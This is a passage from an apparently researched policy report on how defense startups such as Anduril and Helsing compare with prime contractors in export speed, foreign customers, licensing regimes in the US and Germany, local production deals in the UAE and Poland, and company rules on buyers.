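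The army first fired the Altius drones in Taiwan in November 2025, according to O'Connor (2025), in *Weekly Taiwan Arms Sales Tracker*. On June 3, 2026, it fired them at targets at sea for the first time and hit every one, according to ETtoday新聞雲's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026). Some munitions missed or failed to explode in drone exercises at two sites that day, according to 自由時報's *南北同步進行無人機實彈射擊 呂坤修上將：從實彈訓練中找出問題* (2026), but the army was testing several kinds of drone, so the failures may not have involved the Altius. Hitting every target in an exercise is weaker evidence than the drone's poor record in Ukraine, where an enemy was trying to stop it.

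In September 2026, six months after the sale was complete on paper, the Taiwanese press reported that Taiwan's ALTIUS drones had arrived without battery chargers. DSCA's notice to Congress had included chargers, but the supplier's came from China, so the American side dropped them between the approval and the final letter of offer. The army did not notice. American technicians had to recharge the drones, according to 自由時報's *數百架ALTIUS無人機來台有電池卻沒充電器形同癱瘓 國軍急亡羊補牢* (2026). The army replied that the manufacturer had since set up a supply chain free of Chinese parts.

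In December 2025 the State Department approved a second package for Taiwan, worth $1.1 billion according to DSCA's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2025). It includes 1,554 Altius-700M drones, which each carry a 15 kg anti-armor warhead, and 478 smaller Altius-600 reconnaissance drones. Taiwan's legislature then spent months arguing over a special defense budget. According to O'Connor's *Jets and Munitions Begin Delivery* (2026), the defense ministry signed the letter of offer on August 27, 2026, and posted a contract worth $876 million. Deliveries could begin by the end of 2026, but the final deadline has reportedly moved to 2033.

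### Whether Anduril was faster

On June 18, 2024, the US government notified Congress of a second drone sale to Taiwan, worth $60 million, for 720 Switchblade 300s made by AeroVironment. AeroVironment has been publicly traded since 2007 and is neither a venture-backed firm nor a prime contractor. The Switchblade is much smaller than the Altius, with a range of 30 km and a flight time of 20 minutes. Both sales had the same buyer, approval process and starting date.

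Taiwan eventually ordered 685 Switchblades. By September 2025, 66 had arrived, with 150 more due by the end of that year and 469 by the end of 2026. The last batch was reportedly due in September 2026, 27 months after the notice, compared with 21 months for the Altius. In *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update*, O'Connor, Brown and Bell (2026) could not confirm that it had arrived. They also cite a report that several Switchblades crashed during training in August after losing their radio links.

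Anduril therefore finished at least several months earlier, but the two companies delivered their first drones at about the same time. AeroVironment also had a larger customer to serve, the Pentagon, which had picked the Switchblade in May 2024 for the first round of its Replicator program.

The primes' sales to Taiwan look far slower.

| Weapon and maker | Congress notified | First delivery | Status in October 2026 |
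|---|---|---|---|
| Altius-600M, Anduril | June 2024 | August 2025 | All 291 delivered by March 2026 |
| Switchblade 300, AeroVironment | June 2024 | By September 2025 | Final batch unconfirmed |
| MQ-9B drone, General Atomics | November 2020 | 2026 | Two of four in Taiwan |
| F-16 Block 70, Lockheed Martin | August 2019 | October 2026 | Two of 66 delivered |
| JSOW glide bomb, RTX | June 2017 | Expected 2027–28 | None delivered |

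Lockheed's F-16V fighters for Taiwan took more than seven years to start arriving. Taiwan had expected all 66 by the end of 2026. According to BusinessWorld's *US working overtime to speed up delayed F-16V deliveries, Taiwan says* (2025), Taiwan's defense ministry blamed the delays on the move of the production line and other disruptions, and said that contractors were working 20 hours a day to catch up.

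The RTX glide bomb is a fairer comparison for a 12 kg drone than a fighter jet is, because it is also a munition, and its complexity does not easily explain the ten-year wait. But it is one of only three American sales that Taiwan's defense ministry classes as delayed, so it represents a prime contractor's worst performance. The MQ-9B is a drone and still took more than five years, though it is a large aircraft with a wingspan of 24 meters, and Taiwan ordered only four.

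Anduril saved time in manufacturing. Both of its sales took about eight months to go from congressional notice to signature, and a manufacturer could do little to shorten that period. The second sale was held up in Taipei. O'Connor and his coauthors concluded in March 2026 that Taiwan's budget disputes had become a cause of delay, alongside American production capacity.

### China's sanctions

China sanctioned Anduril on July 12, 2024, less than a month after the first Altius notice, freezing the company's assets in China and those of five other American firms. It also froze the assets of three Anduril executives, including Brian Schimpf, and barred them from the country, according to Bloomberg's *China sanctions six US defense companies for Taiwan arms sale* (2024). It did the same to AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi.

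China went further after the second Altius notice. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025) names Palmer Luckey and 20 companies, including Area-I, which developed the Altius before Anduril bought the company. The decree freezes their assets and forbids anyone in China to do business with them.

China has punished both old and new arms makers. The 2025 list also includes units of Northrop Grumman and Boeing. JURIST's *China issues sanctions against 2 US entities over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that Beijing sanctioned General Atomics' aircraft division in April 2024. In December 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sanctioned Shield AI and executives from RTX's Raytheon business and BAE Systems in its *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies and Senior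 Executives* (2024).

WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) predicts that the sanctions will be largely symbolic. That seems right for frozen assets, since Anduril has almost no business in China. Boeing, which sells airliners there, has much more to lose, and China sanctioned only the company's defense operations in St. Louis. But the ban on doing business can hurt a drone maker that relies on Chinese parts. Skydio, an American drone company, had to ration batteries in 2024 after Chinese sanctions cut it off from its supplier.

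In June 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including two drone makers, and forbade firms in other countries to pass such goods on to them. Anduril is not among the ten listed in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026). The missing chargers suggest that the company would have had some trouble under such a ban in 2024, although they were missing because the American side refused to supply Chinese equipment to Taiwan.

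### Kuwait

On June 5, 2026, the State Department approved a much larger sale, $1.98 billion of Anduril counter-drone equipment for Kuwait. The package includes most of the company's counter-drone products. Sentry towers detect incoming drones and send the data to Lattice. Pulsar jams the drones' radio links, and two interceptors, Anvil and the jet-powered Roadrunner-M, destroy the drones. The sale also includes training, generators and mobile command centers, according to Breaking Defense's *US approves $2B sale of Anduril counter-drone systems to Kuwait* (2026).

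Two days earlier, Iran had attacked Kuwait's airport with drones and missiles, killing one person and injuring more than 60 (Stassis, 2026, *US approves Kuwait request to buy nearly $2 billion of counter-drone platforms*). The attack can't have prompted the request, since such cases usually take months or years to reach an announcement. But Iran had been striking Gulf states since the American and Israeli attacks on Tehran earlier in the year, so Kuwait urgently needed the equipment. Zafer Al Ajami, a retired Kuwaiti colonel, told Breaking Defense that cheap Iranian Shahed drones had overwhelmed the country's Patriot batteries at the airport.

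Kuwait was still seeking support from the primes. In January the State Department had approved $800 million of support for Kuwait's Patriots, according to DSCA's *Kuwait* (2026). The department had also approved counter-drone weapons for another Gulf monarchy before it approved Anduril's. In 2022 it cleared a $1 billion system for Qatar that uses RTX's Coyote interceptor.

The approved sale to Kuwait equals about 90 percent of Anduril's 2025 revenue, but the approval doesn't commit Kuwait to buy anything. In October Kuwait awarded a British company a $489 million contract for a nationwide counter-drone system (Singsit, 2026, *MARSS wins $489m Kuwait counter-drone defence contract*). Kuwait may want both systems, or it may buy less from Anduril than the approved amount.

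Kuwait is also governed differently from Taiwan. Its emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. The State Department justified the sale by calling Kuwait a major non-NATO ally and a force for stability in the region, language it commonly uses for the prime contractors' sales to the Gulf. Counter-drone equipment raises fewer worries about repression than attack drones would, although a government can also use surveillance towers and jammers against its own citizens.

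### How Germany licenses an export

Helsing and Quantum Systems normally sign contracts directly with foreign buyers and apply to the German government for permission, much as American companies do in direct commercial sales. The Altius sale, by contrast, went through a government middleman.

German law separates war weapons from other military equipment. The constitution forbids anyone to make, transport or market weapons of war without the federal government's permission, and the War Weapons Control Act sets out how to get it. A company exporting a war weapon needs a license under that act, generally from the economy ministry. It also needs an export license under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). Other military equipment needs only the BAFA license. A strike drone with a warhead, such as Helsing's HX-2, would probably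 require both licenses, whereas an unarmed reconnaissance drone built for an army would usually need only the BAFA license.

The government has more discretion under the War Weapons Control Act, which does not entitle a company to a license. Under the foreign trade law, a company can in principle expect a license unless the authorities have grounds to refuse.

Before signing a contract, a manufacturer may send the German government a preliminary inquiry that names the product and the buyer, which can save a startup from spending months pursuing a customer it could never supply. A favorable answer normally holds if nothing important changes. When the company later applies for approval, it submits a certificate in which the buyer states how it will use the weapon and promises not to pass it on without German consent.

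The economy ministry consults the foreign and defense ministries. They apply the EU's eight criteria and Germany's own political principles, which divide buyers into two groups. For members of the EU and NATO, and for Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland, the government approves exports unless it has a particular reason to refuse. For everyone else, it refuses to export war weapons unless special foreign policy or security interests favor the sale. The principles also generally rule out deliveries to countries at war or close to it, except states defending themselves under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Ukraine, the main foreign user of Helsing's drones, fits that exception. Sales to Taiwan would have been much harder for Germany to approve than they were for the United States.

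Difficult cases go to a committee of senior ministers, chaired by the chancellor, that meets in secret. The government tells the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, about the committee's approvals only afterwards. Members of parliament can only complain about a sale, whereas the US Congress can try to stop a large one beforehand. After delivery, German officials may inspect certain weapons in countries outside the favored group.

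Germany can also block some British exports. BAE Systems assembles Eurofighter Typhoons in England with parts from Germany, so a foreign sale needs German consent. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany held up a Saudi order until January 2024, when it dropped its objection. A company with a German supplier can therefore lose a sale that its own government supports, and a startup that builds drones from parts made across Europe faces the same risk.

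### General Atomics' record

General Atomics was selling drones abroad long before Anduril existed, and its sales show how much a drone maker's customer list depends on the US government. Italy bought its Predators in the early 2000s, and Britain began flying the larger Reaper over Afghanistan in 2007. For years Britain was the only foreign country that the US government allowed to arm the Reaper. It agreed to let Italy do so in 2015.

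Countries outside NATO had a harder time buying American drones. General Atomics designed an unarmed export model, the Predator XP, and the United Arab Emirates ordered it in 2013. The US government turned down Jordan's request for Predators, and Jordan bought armed Chinese drones instead. In 2020 the first Trump administration approved 18 armed MQ-9Bs for the Emirates at almost $3 billion, but the deal stalled under President Biden. India signed for 31 MQ-9Bs in October 2024, seven years after Washington had cleared the sale of an unarmed version. Qatar won approval for eight MQ-9Bs in March 2025, at about the same price as Kuwait's counter-drone package.

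General Atomics wanted to sell to most of these buyers well before it could. The strictest MTCR limits were a large part of the problem for its Reaper drone. Anduril's small drones and interceptors are light enough to avoid those limits, which is a major reason it has not faced the same wait and has had an easier path into the Gulf.

### The customers compared

The table below groups confirmed foreign buyers by their ratings in *Freedom in the World 2025*, an annual index of political rights and civil liberties from the American organization Freedom House. A rating of "Free" serves here as a stand-in for democracy. The last column lists buyers that were at war, or under repeated attack, when they ordered or received weapons. The lists for the four established companies are partial, since Lockheed Martin alone sells to dozens of countries.

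| Company | Rated Free | Rated Partly Free or Not Free | At war or under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Ukraine (through Britain), Kuwait (approved), United Arab Emirates (committed) | Ukraine, Kuwait |
| Shield AI | Japan, Netherlands, Romania | Indonesia, Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Helsing | Sweden (software, through Saab) | Ukraine | Ukraine |
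| Quantum Systems | Australia | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Lockheed Martin | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |
| RTX | Germany, Japan, Poland, Taiwan | Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |
| General Atomics | Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Taiwan | India, United Arab Emirates, Qatar (approved) | None of these |
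| BAE Systems | Australia, Canada, United States | Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Ukraine | Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |

Some of these entries are firmer than others. The Emirates have committed to buying 50 Omen drones from a joint venture with Anduril, which is weaker than a delivered order. Shield AI's row omits Taiwan because the evidence there is of a trial rather than a purchase. *NCSIST and Shield AI complete autonomous drone mission* (Liao, 2026) reports that the company's Hivemind software flew three Taiwanese drones on a joint search mission with the island's state weapons institute in August 2026. The two sides plan to keep working together, so a purchase may follow.

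Every government listed for the four startups also buys from at least one of the established companies. Indonesia flies Lockheed's transport planes, for instance, and Sweden has RTX's Patriot. The startups have not found a class of buyer that the older companies could not reach. This is roughly what one would expect, because the same licensing officials approve both groups' sales and ask the same questions about the buyer.

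The established companies have more authoritarian customers than the startups, particularly in the Gulf. BAE Systems has depended on Saudi Arabia for decades. The difference may come from what the companies make rather than how choosy they are, since the Gulf monarchies have long bought fighters and air defense missiles, which startups don't make. Once drones became the Gulf's most urgent problem, Anduril received approval to sell there too.

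All four startups have weapons or reconnaissance drones in Ukraine. Lockheed, RTX and BAE Systems also have equipment there, so the startups' presence is due more to the war than to how they are financed. Helsing and Quantum Systems stand out because their foreign business depends so heavily on Ukraine.

The startups and the primes differ most clearly in what they sell. The startups export small drones, interceptors, autonomy software and, in Australia's case, an uncrewed submarine. The primes' largest exports are crewed aircraft, missiles and warships, along with decades of maintenance. This difference seems to explain most of Anduril's advantage in speed, because small drones are quick to build and cheap enough to start without a contract. AeroVironment delivered its first Switchblades about as quickly without venture funding. Anduril's willingness to build early probably explains some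 of the remaining gap, but the Taiwan sale can't show how much.

One completed sale is weak evidence. Anduril may have made a special effort for Taiwan, its showcase customer, and the second order, seven times as large, will be a better test of its factories. The public record is also incomplete, because companies announce the orders they win but not the refusals, and the US government publishes notices only for sales above the dollar thresholds. A startup could have sold small batches of drones to a dozen other countries without appearing in any of those notices.

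Anduril has so few notified sales that one approval can substantially change its mix of buyers. Until June 2026, Taiwan was the buyer in both of the notified Anduril sales described here. Kuwait now accounts for 59 percent of the $3.4 billion total. Lockheed could gain or lose a customer of that size with little effect on its mix of buyers.

The startups are also too young to have seen a customer become an enemy. In the 1970s Grumman, now part of Northrop Grumman, sold F-14 fighters to Iran, whose Shah was an American ally. Within a few years, revolutionaries hostile to the United States had overthrown him and taken control of the jets.

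## Building weapons in the customer's country

A factory and the people who know how to run it can keep producing weapons for decades, after imported jets have worn out. Iran under the Shah was due to get both fighters and a factory. In the 1970s Bell Helicopter, part of the American company Textron, began work on a plant near Isfahan where Iranians would build helicopters to its design. The revolution ended the project, but Iran kept the site, which gave the state company HESA its start. HESA now builds attack drones, though not to Bell designs.

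Anduril plans to make drones in the United Arab Emirates and cruise missiles in Poland. Both plans need more from the US government than permission to ship a weapon.

### What Washington has to approve

An ITAR export license for finished weapons covers a stated quantity for a stated buyer. To have a weapon built abroad, an American company needs a manufacturing license agreement, a contract with the foreign manufacturer that the State Department must approve before it takes effect. If the company shares technical data, trains people or helps with engineering without granting the right to manufacture, it needs a technical assistance agreement.

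| What the company exports | Usual approval under ITAR | What the buyer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons | Export license, or a Foreign Military Sale | Use the quantity delivered |
| The right and the means to manufacture | Manufacturing license agreement | Keep producing, and sell to an approved list of countries |
| Technical data, training, engineering help | Technical assistance agreement | Maintain or adapt the weapon, and learn from the work |
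| Software with regular updates | License or technical assistance agreement covering the updates | Gain new capabilities without a new delivery |

A manufacturing license agreement specifies a sales territory, the countries where the foreign partner may sell what it makes. The partner doesn't need new U.S. approval for each customer in that territory, but any sale outside it is a third-party transfer and requires the State Department's written consent. The department has been reviewing its rules on such transfers.

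Congress gets more notice of agreements to manufacture weapons abroad than of small sales. The administration must notify it of any such agreement that covers significant military equipment, including missiles and armed drones, regardless of value.

ITAR also covers weapons built abroad if they contain controlled American parts, however small the American share, or are built from controlled American data. In 2006 Washington used this power to stop Spain from selling Venezuela military transport and patrol planes with American components. The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods are looser, and usually don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. So once local suppliers have replaced most of the American ones, American control over a drone's export can depend on whether the drone counts as military or dual-use.

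### The EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance

EDGE, an arms conglomerate that Abu Dhabi set up in 2019, owns more than 35 companies, which make missiles, drones, armored vehicles and electronics. In November 2025 EDGE and Anduril announced the EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance, a joint venture to build, sell and maintain autonomous systems in the UAE. Their press release, carried by Zawya, describes the venture as jointly owned but doesn't give each company's percentage share.

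The venture's first product is Omen, a drone that takes off standing on its tail, then tips forward to fly like an airplane. It is about 10 feet tall and near the top of a weight class that runs from 55 to roughly 1,300 pounds, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril, EDGE ink joint venture for drone sales*. Anduril had flown prototypes years earlier but couldn't find a suitable engine until it worked with Archer Aviation, an air taxi company, on hybrid-electric propulsion. Shane Arnott, an Anduril senior vice president, said the company wants Omen to do work now done by much larger maritime patrol and special mission aircraft. The release lists surveillance, resupply, air defense sensing and communications relay among Omen's uses but doesn't mention an attack role.

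The UAE has ordered 50 Omens, but Arnott declined to give the price. EDGE is investing nearly $200 million. The companies also cite $850 million from Anduril, but Anduril had already spent that money on autonomy software and drones of Omen's class, and some of it presumably benefits other products. Adding the two sums would overstate what the venture has to spend. The partners aim for full-rate production by the end of 2028.

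The factory in the UAE will supply the Emirates and "other allies," while Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio will fill any American orders. The release also mentions future exports to unnamed "regional and international customers." If Omen falls under ITAR, the sales territory in the manufacturing agreement will determine who those customers can be.

EDGE also gets access to Anduril's Lattice software, which the release says will improve "both new and existing in-scope joint venture systems." These could include weapons that EDGE designed itself, depending on what the partners put in scope. A software agreement could then make a range of Emirati weapons more capable, although no American official licensed the weapons themselves. The release doesn't mention source code, so EDGE may be able to use Lattice without being able to change it.

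Chomsky reported in *EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE* that the venture still needed final approval from both governments when the companies announced it. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a decision. They may have approved it without an announcement, since the State Department doesn't publicize most of the commercial agreements it approves.

It is also unclear which American rules apply. According to Breaking Defense, Omen is a dual-use aircraft, and export controls would apply if it carried military equipment. DroneXL (2025) describes the basic airframe and the core of Lattice as non-military items but gives no source. Even if that is correct, a long-range civilian drone would probably need a Commerce Department license for export to the UAE. The classification would matter more later, when a mostly Emirati-made Omen might drop below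 the 25 percent line.

Iran's war with the United States and Israel has since raised Emirati demand for weapons of all kinds. By April 8, 2026, the UAE's forces had engaged 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to defense ministry figures in Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026). EDGE told Shephard that the attacks had accelerated its plans, and it has opened a European division in Paris. *US firm to start building antidrone tech in the UAE* (Martin, 2026) reports that Powerus, another American company, is also making drone interceptors in the country. Anduril and EDGE teamed up three months before the war began, so the war can't explain their partnership.

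A better explanation is the UAE's longstanding wish to depend less on foreign suppliers, which Rashid (2026) describes in *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE's fast-growing arms industry*. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying the F-35, citing limits on how it could operate the jet among its reasons.

### Where Emirati weapons have gone

The main objection to an export factory in the UAE is the country's record of passing on arms. United Nations experts reported in 2019 that the UAE, along with Jordan and Turkey, had repeatedly broken the arms embargo on Libya. CNN reported the same year that American-made armored vehicles sold to the Saudi-led coalition had reached militias in Yemen outside the coalition's armed forces. The UAE denied breaking its agreements with the United States. An Emirati general said that one of the militias fought under Emirati supervision and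 that the coalition had therefore never given up possession of the vehicles.

Sudan is the most serious case. The UAE is alleged to have flown weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group accused of mass killings in Darfur. A UN panel called the allegations credible in January 2024, but the UAE said the flights carried humanitarian aid. That November, Amnesty International identified armored vehicles in Sudan that were made by Nimr, an EDGE company, and carried French defensive equipment. Amnesty also concluded in 2025 that the UAE had almost certainly passed Chinese guided bombs and howitzers to Sudan. An Emirati official rejected this, saying that the howitzer had been on the international market for nearly a decade and that other countries could have supplied it.

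Some accusations have been wrong. When American Javelin missiles turned up at a rebel base in Libya in 2019, early reports traced them to the UAE, which denied that they were its own. France then admitted buying them. The accusation about the Nimr vehicles in Sudan is harder to dismiss, because they came from EDGE, the group that will help run Anduril's factory. But their presence there doesn't prove that EDGE or the Emirati government sent them directly.

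American officials have had doubts too. In January 2025 Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs said that the UAE was still arming the Rapid Support Forces, contrary to assurances it had given the Biden administration. That June the Senate rejected an attempt to block arms sales to the country. Omen's surveillance role makes it less dangerous to pass on than a howitzer, but a drone that can find targets for other weapons would be useful to any militia.

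### Germany and Poland

In June 2025 Anduril announced a partnership with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, to develop and build European versions of the Barracuda cruise missile and Fury, the uncrewed jet that Anduril is developing to fly alongside American fighters. The two companies also planned to work on solid rocket motors. A year later Schimpf told the Financial Times only that the work was "still ongoing."

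Poland started later but has moved further. The state-owned arms group PGZ signed a first agreement with Anduril in October 2025, a second in July 2026 and a final contract in Washington on December 2, 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Po tej decyzji po pierwszych dniach wojny nie zabraknie nam pocisków* (2026) reports that a PGZ plant in Bydgoszcz, which spent decades repairing mainly Soviet-designed aircraft, will make Barracuda-500M missiles. PGZ wants to assemble the first ones within a year and eventually be able to make about 1,000 a year. Neither the contract's value nor the number of missiles the Polish army will buy is public.

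The contract covers the sale and transfer of technology, and later a Polish version of the missile and launcher, according to Spider's Web's *Polska będzie produkować pociski manewrujące. Historyczna umowa podpisana* (2026). PGZ companies will also take part in further design work. PGZ's deputy head, Arkadiusz Bąk, said the group would be the Barracuda's exclusive co-producer and its exclusive representative for Eastern and Northern Europe. It isn't clear how much Barracuda work this leaves for Rheinmetall.

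Adamowski (2026) reports in *Polish defense giant PGZ to produce Anduril's Barracuda cruise missile* that PGZ hopes to sell the missile to Poland's neighbors with help from SAFE, the EU's program of cheap defense loans. SAFE limits components from outside the EU, the wider European Economic Area and Ukraine to 35 percent of the cost, so PGZ plans to add more Polish and other European suppliers over time. Meeting that limit would make the missile European enough for an EU loan, but if it is built from controlled American designs, Washington will still decide under ITAR which countries can have it.

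A large Anduril plant in Europe is much less certain. In June 2026 Schimpf said the company would consider one, possibly named Arsenal-2. In October Anduril gave that name to its planned submarine-parts shipyard in Maryland. The shipyard is a $6.6 billion project with the US Navy, according to Singsit's *US Navy, Anduril plan $6.6bn Arsenal-2 shipyard in Maryland* (2026), and Anduril is contributing $3.7 billion, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Anduril announces new shipyard for Virginia class components* (2026). The company still wants more European production. Brian Moran, its vice president for Europe, said it might make its new Steelfin air defense missile there (Defense News, *US arms firm Anduril could make interceptors in Europe, executive says*, 2026). Steelfin won't begin flight tests until 2027.

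Anduril is offering local production at a time when many European governments worry about relying on American weapons. The Trump administration demonstrated the risk in March 2025, when it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) says that many governments are weighing cooperation with Washington against the danger of dependence. Their concerns include control over data and digital infrastructure, which is a difficulty for Anduril because its weapons all run on its own software.

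American and European defense companies already have close ties. The German Marshall Fund counts 17 partnerships between the five leading American defense startups and European organizations, and the same number formed by the five leading European startups in the United States. American investors supplied more than a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in European defense technology in 2025. A government that buys from a European startup to avoid American influence may still be buying from a company partly owned by Americans.

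### Licensed production and offsets by the primes

Prime contractors have built weapons in their customers' countries for half a century, partly under offset agreements, in which they promise to place work or investment in the buyer's country in return for an order. When Poland bought 48 F-16s for about $3.5 billion in 2003, Lockheed Martin promised offsets nominally worth about $6 billion, with some investments credited at more than they cost. The UAE has also long required foreign arms suppliers to make offset investments.

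Customer countries have also exported weapons from their local factories. Turkish Aerospace Industries assembled F-16s under license for Turkey's air force and then built 46 for Egypt in the 1990s. The United States arranged the Egyptian sale, so the company could not choose the customer.

The F-35 program spreads the work more widely. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and other partner countries helped pay for the jet's development, and their companies compete to make parts. Final assembly takes place in Texas, at Cameri in Italy and at Nagoya in Japan, and the Italian plant has built jets for both Italy and the Netherlands. Rheinmetall makes center fuselages for the jet in Germany. Few of these partners can alter the jet's software, and all rely on the United States for major updates.

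Turkey's removal from the F-35 program shows how this kind of control works. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system and refused to deliver its jets, including some that Turkey had paid for. Turkish companies were then making more than 900 F-35 parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million to move that work elsewhere. The United States could enforce its terms because Turkey made parts of the jet but could not build a whole one.

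For drones, the closest precedent to the EDGE venture is a plant in Hyderabad that Elbit Systems, an established Israeli arms maker, opened in 2018 with the Indian conglomerate Adani. It was the first plant outside Israel to make Hermes 900 drones. Adani holds the majority stake. Although the plant was set up to meet India's needs, it reportedly sent more than 20 drones to Israel during the war in Gaza.

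### What is new

Sellers have therefore long exported weapons from the customer's country and sent software updates from their own. Anduril differs more clearly in how it designs the product.

Building a fighter jet takes thousands of specialized suppliers, which is one reason prime contractors usually keep the hardest work at home. Anduril says the Barracuda has half as many parts as competing missiles and needs 95 percent less tooling, and that about 70 percent of its components come from civilian markets. It has also made the missile work with four different engines, so a shortage of one doesn't stop production. "We have designed it for localisation from the beginning," Schimpf told the Financial Times. If Anduril's claims are true, a repair plant in Bydgoszcz could learn to build a Barracuda far more easily than an F-35, though no foreign plant has yet shown that it can build the missile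 in quantity.

The missile's low price lets more countries afford a production line. Anduril expects a Barracuda-500M to cost about $200,000, a small fraction of the price of a Tomahawk. At that price, a full year of Polish production, 1,000 missiles, would cost $200 million, less than two F-16s on Taiwan's terms. Taiwan's state weapons institute gave a similar figure, about $216,000 each, when it announced its own plan to build the missile in 2025. Both figures are targets. Moran himself warned that "sovereignty has a cost" and that local production adds money and time. Japan's F-35s, for example, were more expensive to assemble in Nagoya than to import.

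In a typical offset deal, the seller invests in the buyer's country as a condition of the order. In the Emirati case, the state-owned company EDGE is investing in Anduril's product and will share in the product's sales to other customers. Both companies therefore have a financial reason to want as many export customers as possible.

Not all of this is due to venture capital. Cheap missiles are easier to build abroad whoever finances them, and the war in Ukraine persuaded governments that they need thousands of them. Venture money probably matters most in paying for designs before there is a customer, as with Omen.

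### Capacity and control

Schimpf argues for local production on the grounds that the Western alliance can't make enough weapons, which weakens deterrence. He wants allies to add to the total supply, with looser American export controls to help them do it. Planned production in Poland gives his argument some support. The US military has ordered at least 1,000 surface-launched Barracudas a year for three years, starting in 2027, and the Polish plant alone is supposed to match that annual rate. Taiwan's long waits for American weapons are another reason to add production lines.

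Location can help too. The German Marshall Fund points out that countries such as Poland and Romania could keep producing weapons near a future front line if an enemy disrupted shipping across the Atlantic. But a factory near the front is easier to hit. Bydgoszcz is within range of Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, and Iran has shown that it can attack the UAE.

Local production gives buyers some independence, though less than the word "sovereignty" implies. Moran noted that the term can mean secure supply, the ability to do maintenance, or control over software upgrades and later modifications. A Polish plant would provide much of the first two, but Poland could still have to wait for an American company to change the software or for the American government to allow an export.

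The United States risks giving its partners more independence than it intended. Building drones, unlike buying finished ones, teaches a partner's engineers skills they can use on their own designs, and no end-use inspector can take that knowledge back. Refusing to cooperate is also risky. Turkey developed its own armed drones after Washington declined to sell it Predators and Reapers, and it now exports them widely without asking the United States.

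The risk is much smaller in Poland, a NATO member bound by the EU's export rules, than in the UAE, where the joint venture's partner, EDGE, belongs to a government accused of breaking two UN arms embargoes. Washington's main protection in the UAE would be a narrow sales territory and a credible threat to end the agreement. It could also order Anduril to stop updating Lattice. Omen would then gradually become less effective as its software fell behind and enemies learned to jam it, but the UAE factory could still build airframes, and EDGE could try to fly them with its own software.

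## Company rules on buyers and on human control of weapons

An export license permits a sale but doesn't require it, so an arms maker can refuse buyers its government would accept. It can also design a weapon so that a person has to approve each attack. Helsing says it does both. Anduril and the prime contractors leave the choice of buyers to governments, and their statements about human control tend to be less strict than they first appear.

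### Choosing buyers

Helsing began with the slogan "Artificial intelligence to protect democracies." The company writes in its ethics statement that it puts "particular emphasis on determining the democracies we work with." It first used the Economist's Democracy Index to decide which countries qualified, according to Contrary Research, a venture investor's research service. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. It then sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes.

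The index was a poor guide to countries between democracy and authoritarian rule. Ukraine, the main foreign user of Helsing's drones, scored 4.9 in the 2024 edition, which classifies it as a hybrid regime. Flawed democracies score above 6, so a strict cutoff at that level would have excluded Ukraine.

The index also doesn't measure how a country behaves in war, so a company needs other evidence to judge that. Israel scores well above Ukraine, yet in August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza. It lifted the suspension that November.

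Helsing now uses what it calls quantitative and qualitative guidelines to decide which countries it will sell to. Its co-founders make the final decision, and the company holds ethics workshops where staff discuss difficult cases. Helsing writes that these procedures must be transparent, but its ethics statement contains neither the guidelines nor a list of approved countries. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the founders followed their own rules. The founders also own shares, so they have a financial interest in approving sales.

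Anduril holds that elected governments should decide who gets weapons. In February 2026, Palmer Luckey applied the same principle to how armies use technology, asking on X whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. For exports, the principle refers to the American government. The buyer does not have to be elected, so Anduril's dealings with Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are consistent with its position.

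There is a good democratic argument for letting governments, rather than companies, decide which countries can buy weapons, because voters can remove elected leaders who arm the wrong country but can't remove the founders of a company like Helsing. The argument is weaker when a company also campaigns to change the government's rules, as Anduril does by calling for looser export controls.

Anduril's position is the normal one in the arms industry, and the primes have said much the same for years. After the Khashoggi murder in 2018, Marillyn Hewson, then Lockheed Martin's chief executive, said that most of the company's Saudi deals were between governments and that Lockheed would follow American rules. Roger Carr, then the chairman of BAE Systems, told shareholders in 2016 that it was not the company's place to judge other governments.

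Helsing's position is unusual but not new, and it doesn't depend on venture funding. By 2017 Heckler & Koch, a long-established German gunmaker, had limited new business to what it called "green countries." It judged countries by NATO membership or equivalent status, a corruption index from the campaign group Transparency International, and the Democracy Index, which Helsing later tried. Enterprise, a business newsletter, quotes a Guardian report that called Heckler & Koch the first arms company with a more ethical export policy than its own government's. Heckler & Koch published its criteria, which makes its promise easier to check than Helsing's.

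Since 2018, Sweden's national rules have required officials to weigh how democratic a buyer is before they license an arms export, including one by Saab. A poor record doesn't automatically block the sale, and in 2020 the UAE ordered two more radar planes from Saab.

### Whether a refusal has cost anyone a sale

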